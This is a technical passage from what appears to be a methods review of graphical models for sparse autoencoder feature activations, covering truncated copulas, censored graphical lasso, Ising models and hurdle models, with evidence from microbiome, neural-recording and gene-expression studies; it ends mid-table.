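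The repair is necessary because each correlation is estimated from one pair of features alone, so together the correlations may not form a valid matrix. The usual fix replaces the matrix with the nearest valid one and then shrinks all correlations by 1%. This is harmless when the problem is sampling noise, but it can also hide a failure of the model, as the legal-text features show. A and B fire only where C fires, so the method estimates a hidden correlation with C very close to 1 for each of them. A and B fire together on half of each other's tokens, which implies a hidden correlation of about 0.9. But two variables that correlate almost perfectly with a third must correlate almost perfectly with each other. These three features therefore cannot come from a truncated Gaussian copula, and the repair hides this by changing the correlations to ones that could. Narrow features nested inside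 a broad one are common in SAEs, so this conflict would arise often.

Yoon and colleagues prove that, when the model holds, the largest error in the estimated correlations shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log p / n}$ for $p$ variables and $n$ observations, the same rate as for ordinary correlations in Gaussian data. The proof requires hidden correlations that stay away from ±1 and cut-offs that stay within a fixed bound. Loosening the bound on the cut-offs increases the constant in front of the rate, which becomes enormous for rare features.

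### One pair at two firing rates

If two features with a hidden correlation of 0.5 were continuous, their tau would be 1/3. The table gives the corresponding values after truncation.

| | Each fires on 10% of tokens | Each fires on 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, in standard deviations | 1.28 | 3.09 |
| Tokens on which both fire | 3.2% | 0.005% |
| The same figure for independent features | 1% | 0.0001% |
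| Pairs of tokens tied on at least one feature | 93% | 99.99% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.047 | 0.0001 |

Even at the 10% rate, which is very high for an SAE feature, tau depends almost entirely on which features fire. In 5.4% of token pairs, both features fire on one token and neither fires on the other, which counts as agreement. In 0.9%, only the first feature fires on one token and only the second fires on the other, which counts as disagreement. The difference contributes 0.045 to tau. The magnitudes matter only in the remaining 1% of token pairs without ties, which add about 0.002.

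When each feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, the magnitudes contribute practically nothing, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how often the two features fire together. In a million tokens, the expected number of joint firings is 53 at a hidden correlation of 0.5 and one at a correlation of zero. Six joint firings would give an estimate of about 0.18. Negative correlations are almost impossible to detect. At −0.2 the expected number of joint firings is already well below one, so −0.2 and −0.9 are practically indistinguishable. Even independent features would never fire together in more than a third of such samples.

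The Gaussian assumption also matters more at this rate. The method uses only values beyond three standard deviations to estimate the correlation between two variables over their whole range. If the pre-activations are high together more often than they would be under a Gaussian with the same overall correlation, the estimate will be too high, and the error will be hard to detect from the ranks of the activations.

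### Results on microbiome data

In *Microbial Networks in SPRING*, Yoon, Gaynanova and Müller (2019) combine the truncated copula with nodewise regression. Their method, SPRING, feeds the repaired correlation matrix into the lasso and chooses the penalty by how stable the edges are across subsamples. To test it, they took the taxa (groups of related bacteria) present in at least 30% of samples from the American Gut Project, a collection of sequenced stool samples. They then generated hidden Gaussian data from a known sparse graph and gave each variable the distribution, including the zeros, of one of the most abundant taxa.

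They compared SPRING with nodewise regression on the raw counts and with SPIEC-EASI, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers, takes log-ratios and then runs the same regressions. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A score of 1 means the method ranks every true edge above every false one.

| Samples, taxa | True graph | SPRING | SPIEC-EASI | Raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
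| 2,000, 100 | Band | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 2,000, 100 | Clusters | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 2,000, 100 | Scale-free (a few hubs) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 500, 200 | Band | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 500, 200 | Clusters | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 500, 200 | Scale-free (a few hubs) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The poor scores on raw counts are a serious warning about linear graphs. But SPIEC-EASI comes close to SPRING without modelling the zeros, so most of the improvement probably comes from reducing the influence of extreme values. The counts have a median of 3 and a maximum of 176,673. Nonzero feature activations are unlikely to be that skewed, so the linear method should perform better on them. The simulation also favours SPRING because its data came from a Gaussian copula.

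Agreement between methods helped identify true edges. In the cluster graphs with 500 samples, 72% of the edges found only by SPRING were true, compared with 1% of those found only by the raw-count regression. Of the edges that SPRING, SPIEC-EASI and a third log-ratio method all found but the raw-count regression missed, 95% were true. On the real American Gut data, SPRING found 2,725 edges among 481 taxa and the raw-count regression found 1,621, but all four methods had only 601 edges in common.

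*A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (Beveridge, Goldstein and Chung, 2024) tested the copula on five variables simulated from a hurdle model, with outside covariates making them dependent. The copula underestimated the correlations, and the error grew as the covariates' influence on the counts increased. On real gut data, the copula fitted better than the hurdle model in all 50 random splits. However, the hurdle model was a weak competitor there, because it had no covariates and so treated the bacteria as independent.

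Estimating latent correlations for the 481 American Gut taxa at first took almost an hour, because every pair requires repeated evaluation of four-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. Yoon, Müller and Gaynanova (2020), in *Fast computation of latent correlations*, cut this to about five minutes by computing the inverse bridge function once on a grid and interpolating. At that speed per pair, a dictionary of 131,000 features would take about nine months on one processor core, even with only 6,482 tokens. The work splits easily across machines, but the grid is a harder problem. It stops at 99% zeros and has steps of 0.01 in tau. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens is zero on 99.9% of them, and its tau cannot exceed 0.002 in absolute value. Yoon and colleagues warn that interpolation becomes inaccurate as the share of zeros approaches one.

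A recent extension to principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few combinations of them, shows most clearly how information is lost as zeros become more common. In *Truncated Gaussian copula principal component analysis*, Wang, Ni and Gaynanova (2025) simulated 200 observations of 20 variables with four underlying components and set between 0% and 90% of the values to zero. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for components unrelated to the true ones. The error in the components' directions, which depend only on the hidden correlations, rose from 0.08 with no zeros to 0.19 at 70% and 0.45 at 90%. Ordinary principal components on standardised data had larger errors of 0.25 at 70% and 0.79 at 90%. The error in the components' values for individual observations reached 1.00 at 90%, because most of the hidden values had to be estimated.

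Wang and colleagues then applied the method to stool samples from 95 children with leukaemia, after excluding every bacterial family with at least 90% zeros. The same rule would leave fewer than 80 features in a 131,000-feature SAE like those that Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined.

### The censored graphical lasso

*L1-Penalized Censored Gaussian Graphical Model* (Augugliaro, Abbruzzo and Vinciotti, 2018) uses a related method based on the full likelihood instead of ranks. A value is censored when it lies beyond a known limit of the measuring instrument, so we know only which side of the limit it is on. The model assumes that the variables are Gaussian on the measurement scale, with no unknown transformation. This assumption is stronger than the copula's, but it lets the method make full use of the magnitudes.

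The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. The first uses the current precision matrix to compute the expected value of each censored entry, given the observed entries in the same row and the known limits. It also computes the expected squares and products needed for the covariance matrix. The second step runs an ordinary graphical lasso on the completed covariance matrix. Computing the expected products exactly is infeasible beyond small problems, so the method approximates the expected product of two censored entries by the product of their expected values. In a test with ten variables, this changed the estimates very little. With SAE features, however, nearly every entry in a row would be censored, so most of the covariance matrix would depend on this approximation.

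In the main simulation, with 100 observations of 50 variables, half the variables had half of their values censored. The mean squared error of the precision matrix was 8.8 for the censored method, 103 for a graphical lasso that filled in the detection limit, and 97 for a method that treated the censored values as missing at random. A linear feature graph essentially fills in the limit when it treats zeros as ordinary numbers. The censored method also ranked edges better, with an area under the curve of 0.60 against 0.46 and 0.37 for the other two, but its area fell to 0.34 with 200 variables.

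Augugliaro and colleagues also analysed gene activity in 770 mouse cells. They dropped genes with more than 70% censored values, partly because such genes might cause computational problems. The graph over the remaining 30 genes contained about 80% of all possible edges, and a graph that dense does little to separate direct links from indirect ones. *The Conditional Censored Graphical Lasso Estimator* (Augugliaro and Sottile, 2019) later extended the model to adjust for outside variables. In a feature graph, those might include the type of document a token comes from.

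### When the middle variable is silent

Even if the truncated copula is exactly right and the estimates are perfect, the latent graph can differ from the activation graph because truncation, unlike an increasing function, has no inverse.

In the same chain of hidden Gaussian variables A–C–B, suppose each link has a correlation of 0.7, so that A and B correlate at $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The latent graph still has no A–B edge, but now the magnitudes above the cut-offs are visible. When C fires, its activation gives its hidden value exactly, and A and B are independent given that value. When C is silent, we know only that its hidden value is below the cut-off. A and B still vary with that value, so they remain dependent.

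If C fires on 10% of tokens, the hidden correlation between A and B on the other 90% is 0.41. If C fires on 0.1%, the hidden correlation on the remaining tokens is 0.487, almost the same as over all tokens. When all three features fire at the 0.1% rate, A and B fire together on tokens where C does not fire roughly thirty times as often as independent features would. So the activation graph has a strong A–B edge that is missing from the latent graph.

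The result holds for other numbers too. *Bayesian Gaussian Copula Factor Models for Mixed Data* (2011) contains a proof for a discrete middle variable, whose observed value likewise only narrows its hidden value to a range. Within that range, the chance that A falls below any given level either only rises or only falls as hidden C rises, and the same is true of B. Two quantities that change this way with C must be correlated, so A and B remain dependent unless one of them is unrelated to C. The same argument applies to a silent feature. In longer chains, dependence can pass through several silent features in a row, so a sparse latent graph will generally produce an activation graph that links every pair of features in each connected part, though many of these links will be weak.

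The right graph to estimate depends on what the zeros hide. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) starts from a similar three-variable problem and treats the extra dependence as an error, because it is interested in the continuous quantities behind the coarse measurements. It derives a test for independence among these hidden variables, and *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) has the same goal but uses discretised observations alone. Testing the hidden variables is clearly the right goal when the zeros represent bacteria below a detection limit.

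For SAE features, the latent graph's one real advantage is that it correctly attributes the dependence between A and B to C. But a missing edge between A and B in the latent graph doesn't mean that their activations are independent given the other activations. In the chain of rare features, that interpretation would be wrong on 99.9% of tokens.

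## The case for modelling only which features fire

Recording only whether each feature fired avoids the need to model the magnitudes. Each token then yields a list of on/off indicators, for which zero is an ordinary value. Researchers usually name a feature after the tokens on which it fires, so a graph over firing stays close to what the names describe. When features are rare, the rank-based estimates behind the latent graph also depend almost entirely on firing, so discarding the magnitudes may lose less information than it seems. The usual model for such indicators is the Ising model.

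### Fields and couplings

Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on a token and 0 if it doesn't. The Ising model gives each pattern of firing and silence the probability

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The field $h_i$ is the log odds that feature $i$ fires when all the others are silent. The coupling $J_{ij}$ raises or lowers the chance that $i$ and $j$ fire together.

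To see why a zero coupling means conditional independence, hold every feature except $i$ and $j$ fixed and compare the four remaining patterns. All other terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{P(1,1\mid\text{rest})\,P(0,0\mid\text{rest})}{P(1,0\mid\text{rest})\,P(0,1\mid\text{rest})} = e^{J_{ij}}.$$

The left side is an odds ratio, which equals one exactly when two on/off variables are independent. So $J_{ij}=0$ means that $i$ and $j$ are independent given the rest, and the couplings do for on/off data what the precision matrix does for Gaussian data. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, work through a chain of three variables in which each end has a coupling of 2 with the middle. The two ends are on together 22% of the time, against 17% if they were independent. Once the middle variable is known, their odds ratio is exactly one. (Many authors code silence as −1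 instead of 0. This divides every coupling by four but leaves its sign and its zeros alone.)

The model requires every pattern to have a positive probability, which nested features violate. In the legal-text example, A never fires without C, so calculating the odds ratio for A and C requires dividing by zero, and the best-fitting coupling is infinite. TopK rules out many more patterns by capping how many features can fire at once.

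Besides positivity, the Ising model assumes that features interact only in pairs. Suppose three features each fire half the time, and any two fire together exactly as often as they would if independent, but the number firing at once is odd more often than even. A fitted Ising model will have no couplings, yet the first two features are dependent once we know whether the third fired. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) explains that the Ising model is the least structured distribution that matches the observed firing rates and pairwise co-firing rates. That makes it a sensible default, but a missing coupling implies conditional independence only if the real distribution has no three-way interactions like this one.

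### Fitting by logistic regression

Computing $Z$ means adding up $2^p$ terms for $p$ features. Ten features have 1,024 patterns, while 512 features have about $10^{154}$. The conditional probabilities avoid the problem, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(s_i=1\mid\text{rest})}{P(s_i=0\mid\text{rest})} = h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j.$$

This is a logistic regression of one feature's firing on the firing of all the others, and its coefficients are the couplings $J_{ij}$. The product of these conditional probabilities over all features is the pseudo-likelihood, which a computer can maximise in place of the true likelihood. One can fit all the regressions together, forcing $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$, or fit them separately and reconcile the two estimates for each pair.

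Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, add a lasso penalty to each separate regression and take the predictors with non-zero coefficients as neighbours. This is Meinshausen and Bühlmann's nodewise method with logistic regression in place of linear regression. The method works on the legal-text features despite their impossible patterns. In the population, any penalty small enough to keep C as a predictor of A gives C a finite positive coefficient and B a coefficient of zero.

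The method comes with a recovery theorem. Suppose no variable has more than $d$ neighbours, the sample size satisfies $n > L d^3\log p$ for some constant $L$, and the penalty satisfies

$$\lambda \ge \frac{16(2-\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}.$$

Then, with high probability, the estimated graph contains no false edges and includes every true edge whose coupling, in the ±1 coding, has absolute value at least $(10/C_{\min})\sqrt{d}\,\lambda$. The constants $\alpha$ and $C_{\min}$ come from two conditions on the regressions. The incoherence condition limits how strongly a variable's neighbours can predict its non-neighbours, and $\alpha$ is the remaining margin. The dependency condition requires the information in the data about every combination of the neighbours' coefficients to be at least $C_{\min}$.

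Both conditions are hard to meet for SAE features. If one of a feature's neighbours has an exact duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, that neighbour predicts the duplicate perfectly and the margin $\alpha$ is zero. Rare firing makes $C_{\min}$ tiny. The theorem's model has no fields, so every variable in it is on exactly half the time. Fields are easy to add to the regressions, but for a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens $C_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.004. Even if the same bound still held, it would guarantee recovery only of couplings of at least $2{,}500\sqrt{d}\,\lambda$. The method may well find weaker ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

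In *Bayesian Model Selection for High-Dimensional Ising Models, With Applications to Educational Data*, Park, Jin and Schweinberger (2019) call such assumptions "hard, if not impossible to verify". They add that the method makes it difficult to measure the uncertainty of an estimated edge. Their Bayesian alternative measures that uncertainty, and in their simulations it was more robust when the model omitted a relevant outside variable. But their largest application had 70 test questions and 2,485 parameters, whereas a model of an SAE with 32,768 features would have about 537 million couplings.

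In practice the penalty usually comes from the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), which trades fit against the number of neighbours. For a regression with log-likelihood $\ell$ and $k$ neighbours, one picks the $\lambda$ that minimises

$$-2\ell + k\log n + 2\gamma k\log(p-1).$$

The last term accounts for the number of candidate neighbours that could have entered by luck. With the common choice $\gamma=0.5$, a million tokens and 32,768 features, each extra neighbour must raise the log-likelihood by about 12. Two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would have to fire together roughly ten times to reach that threshold, compared with the one joint firing expected by chance.

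### The precedent in neural recordings

Neuroscientists had similar data long before SAEs existed. Within a window of 20 milliseconds, a neuron usually either fires once or stays silent. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes (*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, 2006). Ninety percent of the pairwise correlations lay between −0.02 and 0.1, so most pairs of cells looked nearly independent. But ten cells fired together several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have done so once in three weeks.

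They then fitted Ising models to groups of ten cells, using 55 parameters to describe 1,024 patterns. These models captured about 90% of the total correlation in a group, measured as the difference in entropy between independent cells and the real data. The models also separated direct from indirect links. In one trio, cells A and B had a coupling of only −0.02 but a correlation of 0.11, because both were strongly coupled to C. In another, two cells with a positive coupling had almost no correlation, because the indirect effect through a third cell cancelled the direct one.

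The fit surprised neuroscientists. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* notes that a single cell deeper in the retina can drive many output cells at once, which should produce dependence among more than two cells. Other researchers soon found similar results in the primate retina. Schneidman and colleagues also extrapolated to larger networks and predicted that groups of about 200 cells would be strongly ordered.

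Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that small groups can't support such extrapolation. When the expected number of active cells per window is well below one, three cells so seldom fire together that misjudging those events barely affects a model's fit. A pairwise model then fits well whatever the true distribution is. As the group grows, its error relative to an independent model rises in proportion to $N-2$, where $N$ is the number of cells. The fit becomes informative only when $N$ is well above one divided by the average firing probability. Schneidman and colleagues' groups had about 0.35 active cells per window, too few for a good fit to be informative.

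For an SAE with 32,768 features, of which 64 fire on an average token, the crossover comes at 512 features. Ten features are far below that and the whole dictionary is far above it, so a good pairwise fit to the ten would reveal almost nothing about the dictionary.

Roudi and colleagues also found that couplings take a very simple form below the crossover:

$$J_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P(i\text{ and }j\text{ both fire})}{P(i\text{ fires})\,P(j\text{ fires})}.$$

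The right side is the pointwise mutual information, which you can compute from the counts for two features without fitting a graph. If the fitted couplings follow this formula, the Ising model adds very little. The formula can fail when features fire together far more often than chance, as SAE features often do. In the legal-text example, the pointwise mutual information of A and B is log 100, or about 4.6, while their coupling given C is zero. So fitting the model is worthwhile mainly when some feature in it explains much of another's firing.

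Later work has not settled how widely pairwise models apply. In *Successes and failures of simple statistical physics models* (2021), the same model matches one group of cells in detail but fails for another group in the same area under the same conditions. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) argues that pairwise models should be expected to fit strongly coupled systems well, even random ones. If so, a good fit is only weak evidence about how the system works.

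Changing conditions can also produce false couplings. Gaudreault and Shimazaki (2018), in *State-space analysis of an Ising model reveals contributions of pairwise interactions*, fitted an Ising model whose parameters varied over time to cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. Couplings accounted for only about 2% of the gap in entropy between the fitted model and completely random firing. That gap includes the effect of the firing rates, so the figure doesn't contradict the 90% from the retina. They warn that fitting a model with fixed parameters can produce false couplings between cells whose firing rates change together. A text corpus has the same problem. Features for legal language are all more active in contracts, so if no feature in the model marks the type of document, a single Ising model fitted to the whole corpus will have edges among them.

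### Couplings as a guide to concept manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, applied the Ising model to SAE features and studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour, year or time of the week. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vectors for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. The days of the week, for instance, form a circle.

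An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, a few features span the space containing the manifold, and all of them fire at every point on the manifold. In tiling, each feature fires on only one region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" when the regions barely overlap, and "dilution" when many redundant features cover each region. In every case, the researcher has to find out which features belong together.

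Bhalla and colleagues reject Gaussian graph selection because its likelihood is wrong for SAE activations, which are sparse and non-negative and, with TopK, limited in how many can be non-zero. They conclude that it "would yield inconsistent estimates" of the conditional-independence graph, though a wrong likelihood doesn't always lead to a wrong graph. They instead replace each activation with +1 or −1 and use the Ising model, citing a theorem that its non-zero couplings are exactly the edges of the graph. As they state it, the theorem requires only that every pattern have positive probability. The three-feature example above meets that condition but still has no couplings.

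Their procedure has four steps.

1. Fit all the couplings together by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, keeping the coupling matrix symmetric throughout.
2. Choose the penalty by EBIC with $\gamma=0.5$.
3. Apply Louvain community detection, which looks for groups with unusually heavy connections inside them, to the absolute values of the couplings.
4. Check whether a few principal components describe each group's activations, as they should if the group represents a manifold.

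Taking absolute values matters because features that tile a manifold may rarely fire together, and a method that used only positive couplings would put them in different groups. The signs help to classify each group. Bhalla and colleagues score each pair of features in a group as +1 for a positive coupling, −1 for a negative one and 0 for none, and take the average. A small group with an average near +1 indicates capture, since its features all fire together. A large group indicates shattering if its average is near −1 and dilution if its signs are mixed.

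This reading is reasonable for large, well-estimated couplings, but negative couplings like that are hard to obtain when features are rare. Suppose two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and never fire together. If they were independent, they would fire together on average once in a million tokens. Over that many tokens, adding a negative coupling therefore raises the log-likelihood by only about 1, which is too little for EBIC to include an edge between them.

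A tight group of couplings need not consist of direct links. Epskamp and colleagues show that an unobserved common cause joins every pair of the variables it drives, as it does in Gaussian data. They also prove that an Ising model has exactly the same distribution as a certain model with hidden causes and no direct links. A position on a manifold is a hidden cause of this kind. The edges inside a group are therefore useful for finding groups, since Bhalla and colleagues are looking for the common cause, but they are poor evidence of direct links between individual features.

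### A benchmark with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic data. They defined eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, with six variants of each. This gave 48 manifolds, each placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each observation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million observations, with between 3 and 25 features active at a time.

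Capture worked best with about four active features, and with more, the SAEs moved into dilution. The couplings showed clean blocks matching the true manifolds when roughly 8 to 16 features were active. With fewer, the blocks were faint because manifolds shared features, and with more, the blocks fragmented. Decoding only the features in a recovered group reproduced the shape of its manifold. So firing patterns alone can show which features belong together, even when no compact set of features captures the manifold.

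The benchmark is easier than real text in two ways. With 16 of 512 features active, an average feature fires on 3% of observations, and two unrelated features would fire together in nearly a thousand of every million observations, so mutual exclusion is easy to see. The four manifolds in each observation are also chosen uniformly at random, so no two concepts tend to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model to separate features of one manifold from features of different concepts that often appear in the same text. The benchmark has no such pairs, and simple co-firing counts might have shown the same blocks.

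### Nine features in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of the language model, using 500 million tokens of text. None represented the manifolds compactly. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when there were already many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies, so these SAEs are in the dilution regime. According to the paper, community detection on the couplings works worst in this regime, because mixed signs and overlapping subgroups leave no well-defined communities.

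They then compared five ways of measuring how closely two features are related. For each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), they took the three features that a supervised selection ranked highest. A good measure should give high values within each trio and low values between trios.

| Measure | What it uses | Adjusts for other features? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Feature directions | No | Failed |
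| Pearson correlation | Magnitudes | No | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | Firing | No | Not among the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | Firing | No | Clear separation |
| Ising coupling | Firing | Yes | Clear separation |

Conditional co-activation is the probability that one feature fires given that another does. It ignores every other feature in the dictionary, yet it separated the trios about as well as the Ising couplings, so the comparison gives no evidence that conditioning on other features helped. The comparison suggests that whether features fire is more useful than their raw magnitudes for this task, but this is uncertain because pointwise mutual information also uses firing and did less well.

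The five measures did not include partial correlation, which would have shown whether magnitudes still fail after adjustment for the other features. The choice between the firing graph and the linear graph depends on that result, and plain correlation is not a substitute because it doesn't adjust for the other features.

The test is also very small. Nine features make 36 pairs, only nine of which join features from the same trio, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the result from a heat map. If they fitted the Ising model to those nine features alone, each coupling was conditional on just seven others. The way they selected features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Their greedy procedure adds the feature whose direction best explains what the earlier choices left unexplained, which favours features that point in different directions.

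They also ran the whole procedure without supervision on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features. It found communities they already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. These are promising leads, but the paper doesn't report how many communities the procedure found or how many had no recognisable shape, so the success rate is unknown. They call recovering manifolds this way "possible but unreliable", and recommend it only until SAEs can represent curved structures directly.

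Individual features matched poorly across SAE designs, but the group of features belonging to a known manifold described it in much the same way. Such a group may therefore persist across SAEs even when the graph's edges between its members don't.

### What binarising discards

A feature's activation rises and falls smoothly along the manifold of years. Some features peak every ten years, following the last digit, while others follow the decade. The indicator records only whether the year fell in the feature's range, so a weak activation at the edge counts the same as the peak.

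When only firing is modelled, a real activation counts the same as one of the false positives that a plain ReLU lets through. JumpReLU removes many of these false positives, so a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE could have different firing graphs even if they reconstruct the same activations equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues count the features that represent a synthetic manifold, they drop each feature's lowest 10% of non-zero values to guard against weak activations, but their Ising fit treats any value above zero as firing.

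Because it ignores magnitudes, the firing graph can miss edges that the activation graph contains and add edges between features that are only indirectly related. Magnitudes also determine whether one feature can replace another. If two features always fired on the same tokens but with unrelated strengths, they would look like duplicates in the firing graph. Deleting either would still damage the SAE's reconstruction, because the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's magnitude.

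## The case for modelling firing and magnitude together

A hurdle model jointly models whether a feature fires and how strongly it fires when it does. It is the only one of the four approaches that targets the activation graph itself. Geneticists needed such a model once they could measure single cells, because a gene is often off in a given cell, with a recorded value of zero, while its values in other cells cluster around a typical level. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016) built a graphical model from this idea in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*.

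McDavid and colleagues did not assume a hidden Gaussian because the positive values in single-cell data are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If the zeros were low values below a detection limit, the recorded values would look like a bell curve with its lower side cut away. Plotting an SAE feature's non-zero activations would show whether they have this cut-off shape. McDavid and colleagues concede that laboratory technique probably plays some part in the zeros in single-cell data, because the on/off pattern also appears among technical replicates.

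### Four numbers per pair

Let $y_i$ be the activation of feature $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The multivariate hurdle model has the density

$$\log f(y) = v^\top G v + v^\top H y - \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top K y - C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $G$ links firing with firing, $H$ links firing with magnitude, and $K$ links magnitude with magnitude. $G$ and $K$ are symmetric but $H$ need not be, so each pair of features has four numbers. Suppose feature $a$ responds to legal language and feature $b$ to dates.

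| Entry | What a non-zero value adds to the model |
|---|---|
| $g_{ab}$ | Dates turn up more (or less) often where the legal feature fires. |
| $h_{ab}$ | The date feature is stronger or weaker where the legal feature fires. |
| $h_{ba}$ | The legal feature is stronger or weaker where the date feature fires. |
| $k_{ab}$ | When both fire, their magnitudes rise and fall together (negative $k_{ab}$) or in opposition (positive). |

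If every feature fired on every token, $K$ would be an ordinary Gaussian precision matrix. If magnitudes carried no information, $G$ would hold the couplings of an Ising model.

The two features are conditionally independent exactly when

$$g_{ab}=h_{ab}=h_{ba}=k_{ab}=0.$$

The density then splits into two factors, as it does for Gaussian data. A single non-zero entry is enough to create an edge, so two features with linked magnitudes share an edge even if their firing isn't linked.

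It is tempting to go further and sort the edges into firing links and magnitude links, but the individual entries don't support that. Suppose we record each non-zero activation as its distance from a typical value $m_i$, which changes nothing about what the data contain. $K$ stays the same, but the coefficient for joint firing changes from $2g_{ab}$ to

$$2g_{ab} + h_{ab}m_b + h_{ba}m_a - k_{ab}m_am_b.$$

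If only $k_{ab}$ was non-zero before the shift, at −0.1, and both typical values are 5, moving the origin to those values gives the pair a firing coefficient of 2.5. The edge is present either way, but its apparent type depends on the origin.

With $p$ features there are $2^p$ firing patterns. Each could have its own means and covariances, but the hurdle model derives them all from one $H$ and one $K$. The model also includes only pairwise interactions and requires every firing pattern to have positive probability. Narrow features nested inside a broad one violate this requirement, as they did for the Ising model.

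### Balancing the two parts

$C$ is as hard to compute as the Ising model's $Z$, so McDavid and colleagues also use nodewise regression. Each feature $b$ has two linear predictors, both built from the pair $(v_a, y_a)$ for every other feature $a$:

$$\alpha_b = g_{bb} + \sum_{a\neq b}\big(2g_{ab}v_a + h_{ba}y_a\big), \qquad \beta_b = h_{bb} + \sum_{a\neq b}\big(h_{ab}v_a - k_{ab}y_a\big).$$

When $b$ fires, its magnitude is normal with mean $\beta_b/k_{bb}$ and variance $1/k_{bb}$. The log odds that $b$ fires are $\alpha_b + \beta_b^2/(2k_{bb})$ plus a constant. Anything that shifts the magnitude therefore usually shifts the chance of firing too.

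The edge between $a$ and $b$ disappears only when all four coefficients linking them are zero, but an ordinary lasso zeroes coefficients individually. The group lasso collects the four in a vector $\theta_a$ and adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_a\sqrt{\theta_a^\top\theta_a}$, which can set them all to zero together.

This penalty treats the four coefficients as comparable, although two act on log odds and two on magnitudes. If someone recorded activations in units a hundred times smaller, the numbers would be a hundred times larger, the magnitude coefficients would shrink, and the penalty would barely affect them. The choice of units would therefore affect which links enter the graph. Standardising the predictors doesn't solve the problem, because the same $v_a$ and $y_a$ appear in both equations.

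McDavid and colleagues replace the penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_a\sqrt{\theta_a^\top M_a\theta_a},$$

where $M_a$ measures how precisely the data would determine the four coefficients if $b$ were unrelated to every other variable. They call this penalty anisometric. It works approximately like a score test, in which a pair enters the graph when the joint evidence against four zeros is strong enough, whatever the units.

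The regressions can also adjust for outside variables without penalising their coefficients. McDavid and colleagues adjust for the share of genes detected in each cell and, in one dataset, for the donor. The counterparts for a feature graph would be the number of features active on a token and the type of document.

### Simulated gene networks

McDavid and colleagues compared two versions of the hurdle method, one with each penalty, against four others:

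- linear regression with a lasso
- the same regression after transforming each variable to a bell curve
- logistic regression on the on/off indicators
- Aracne, which links genes with high mutual information and then prunes indirect links

They simulated chains of 16 to 128 genes and a 500-gene network based on *E. coli*, with 100 to 12,500 observations. To compare the methods at their best, they gave each one the penalty that found the most true edges while keeping the false discovery rate below 10%. Nobody could do this in practice, because choosing that penalty requires knowing the true graph.

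The hurdle method with the anisometric penalty found more true edges than its competitors when all four numbers contributed to each link. Logistic regression did better when the links ran only through $G$, because the hurdle method still tests four numbers where one would do. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a chi-squared test needs a statistic of about 24 with one degree of freedom and about 33 with four, so the hurdle method would need roughly 40% more tokens to detect a link that exists only in the firing.

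The hurdle model still performed well when the data violated its assumptions. One test added heavy-tailed noise to the non-zero values, and another set hidden Gaussian variables to zero with a probability that depended on their values. On the *E. coli* network with 100 observations, reporting only the strongest edges would have given a false discovery rate above 20% with every method except the hurdle model. McDavid and colleagues judged perfect recovery of the graph impractical at realistic sample sizes, even with the right model.

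They also simulated older experiments that measure many cells at once. Averaging Gaussian data preserves conditional independence, but adding up on/off data from just two cells generally destroys it. Recovering a chain from ten-cell averages was nearly impossible, although averaging barely affected recovery of the *E. coli* network, which has a few highly connected genes. So even a perfect method applied to CircuitLasso's sentence averages may not find the token-level graph.

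### Two sets of immune cells

The first real dataset covered 65 genes in 465 T follicular helper cells, a type of immune cell. On average, a gene was on in 27% of cells. McDavid and colleagues used each method to estimate a network of about 24 edges, then compared the networks using a distance that ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no shared edges).

| | Linear, centred values | Linear, raw values | Logistic |
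|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear, centred values | | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Linear, raw values | | | 0.39 |

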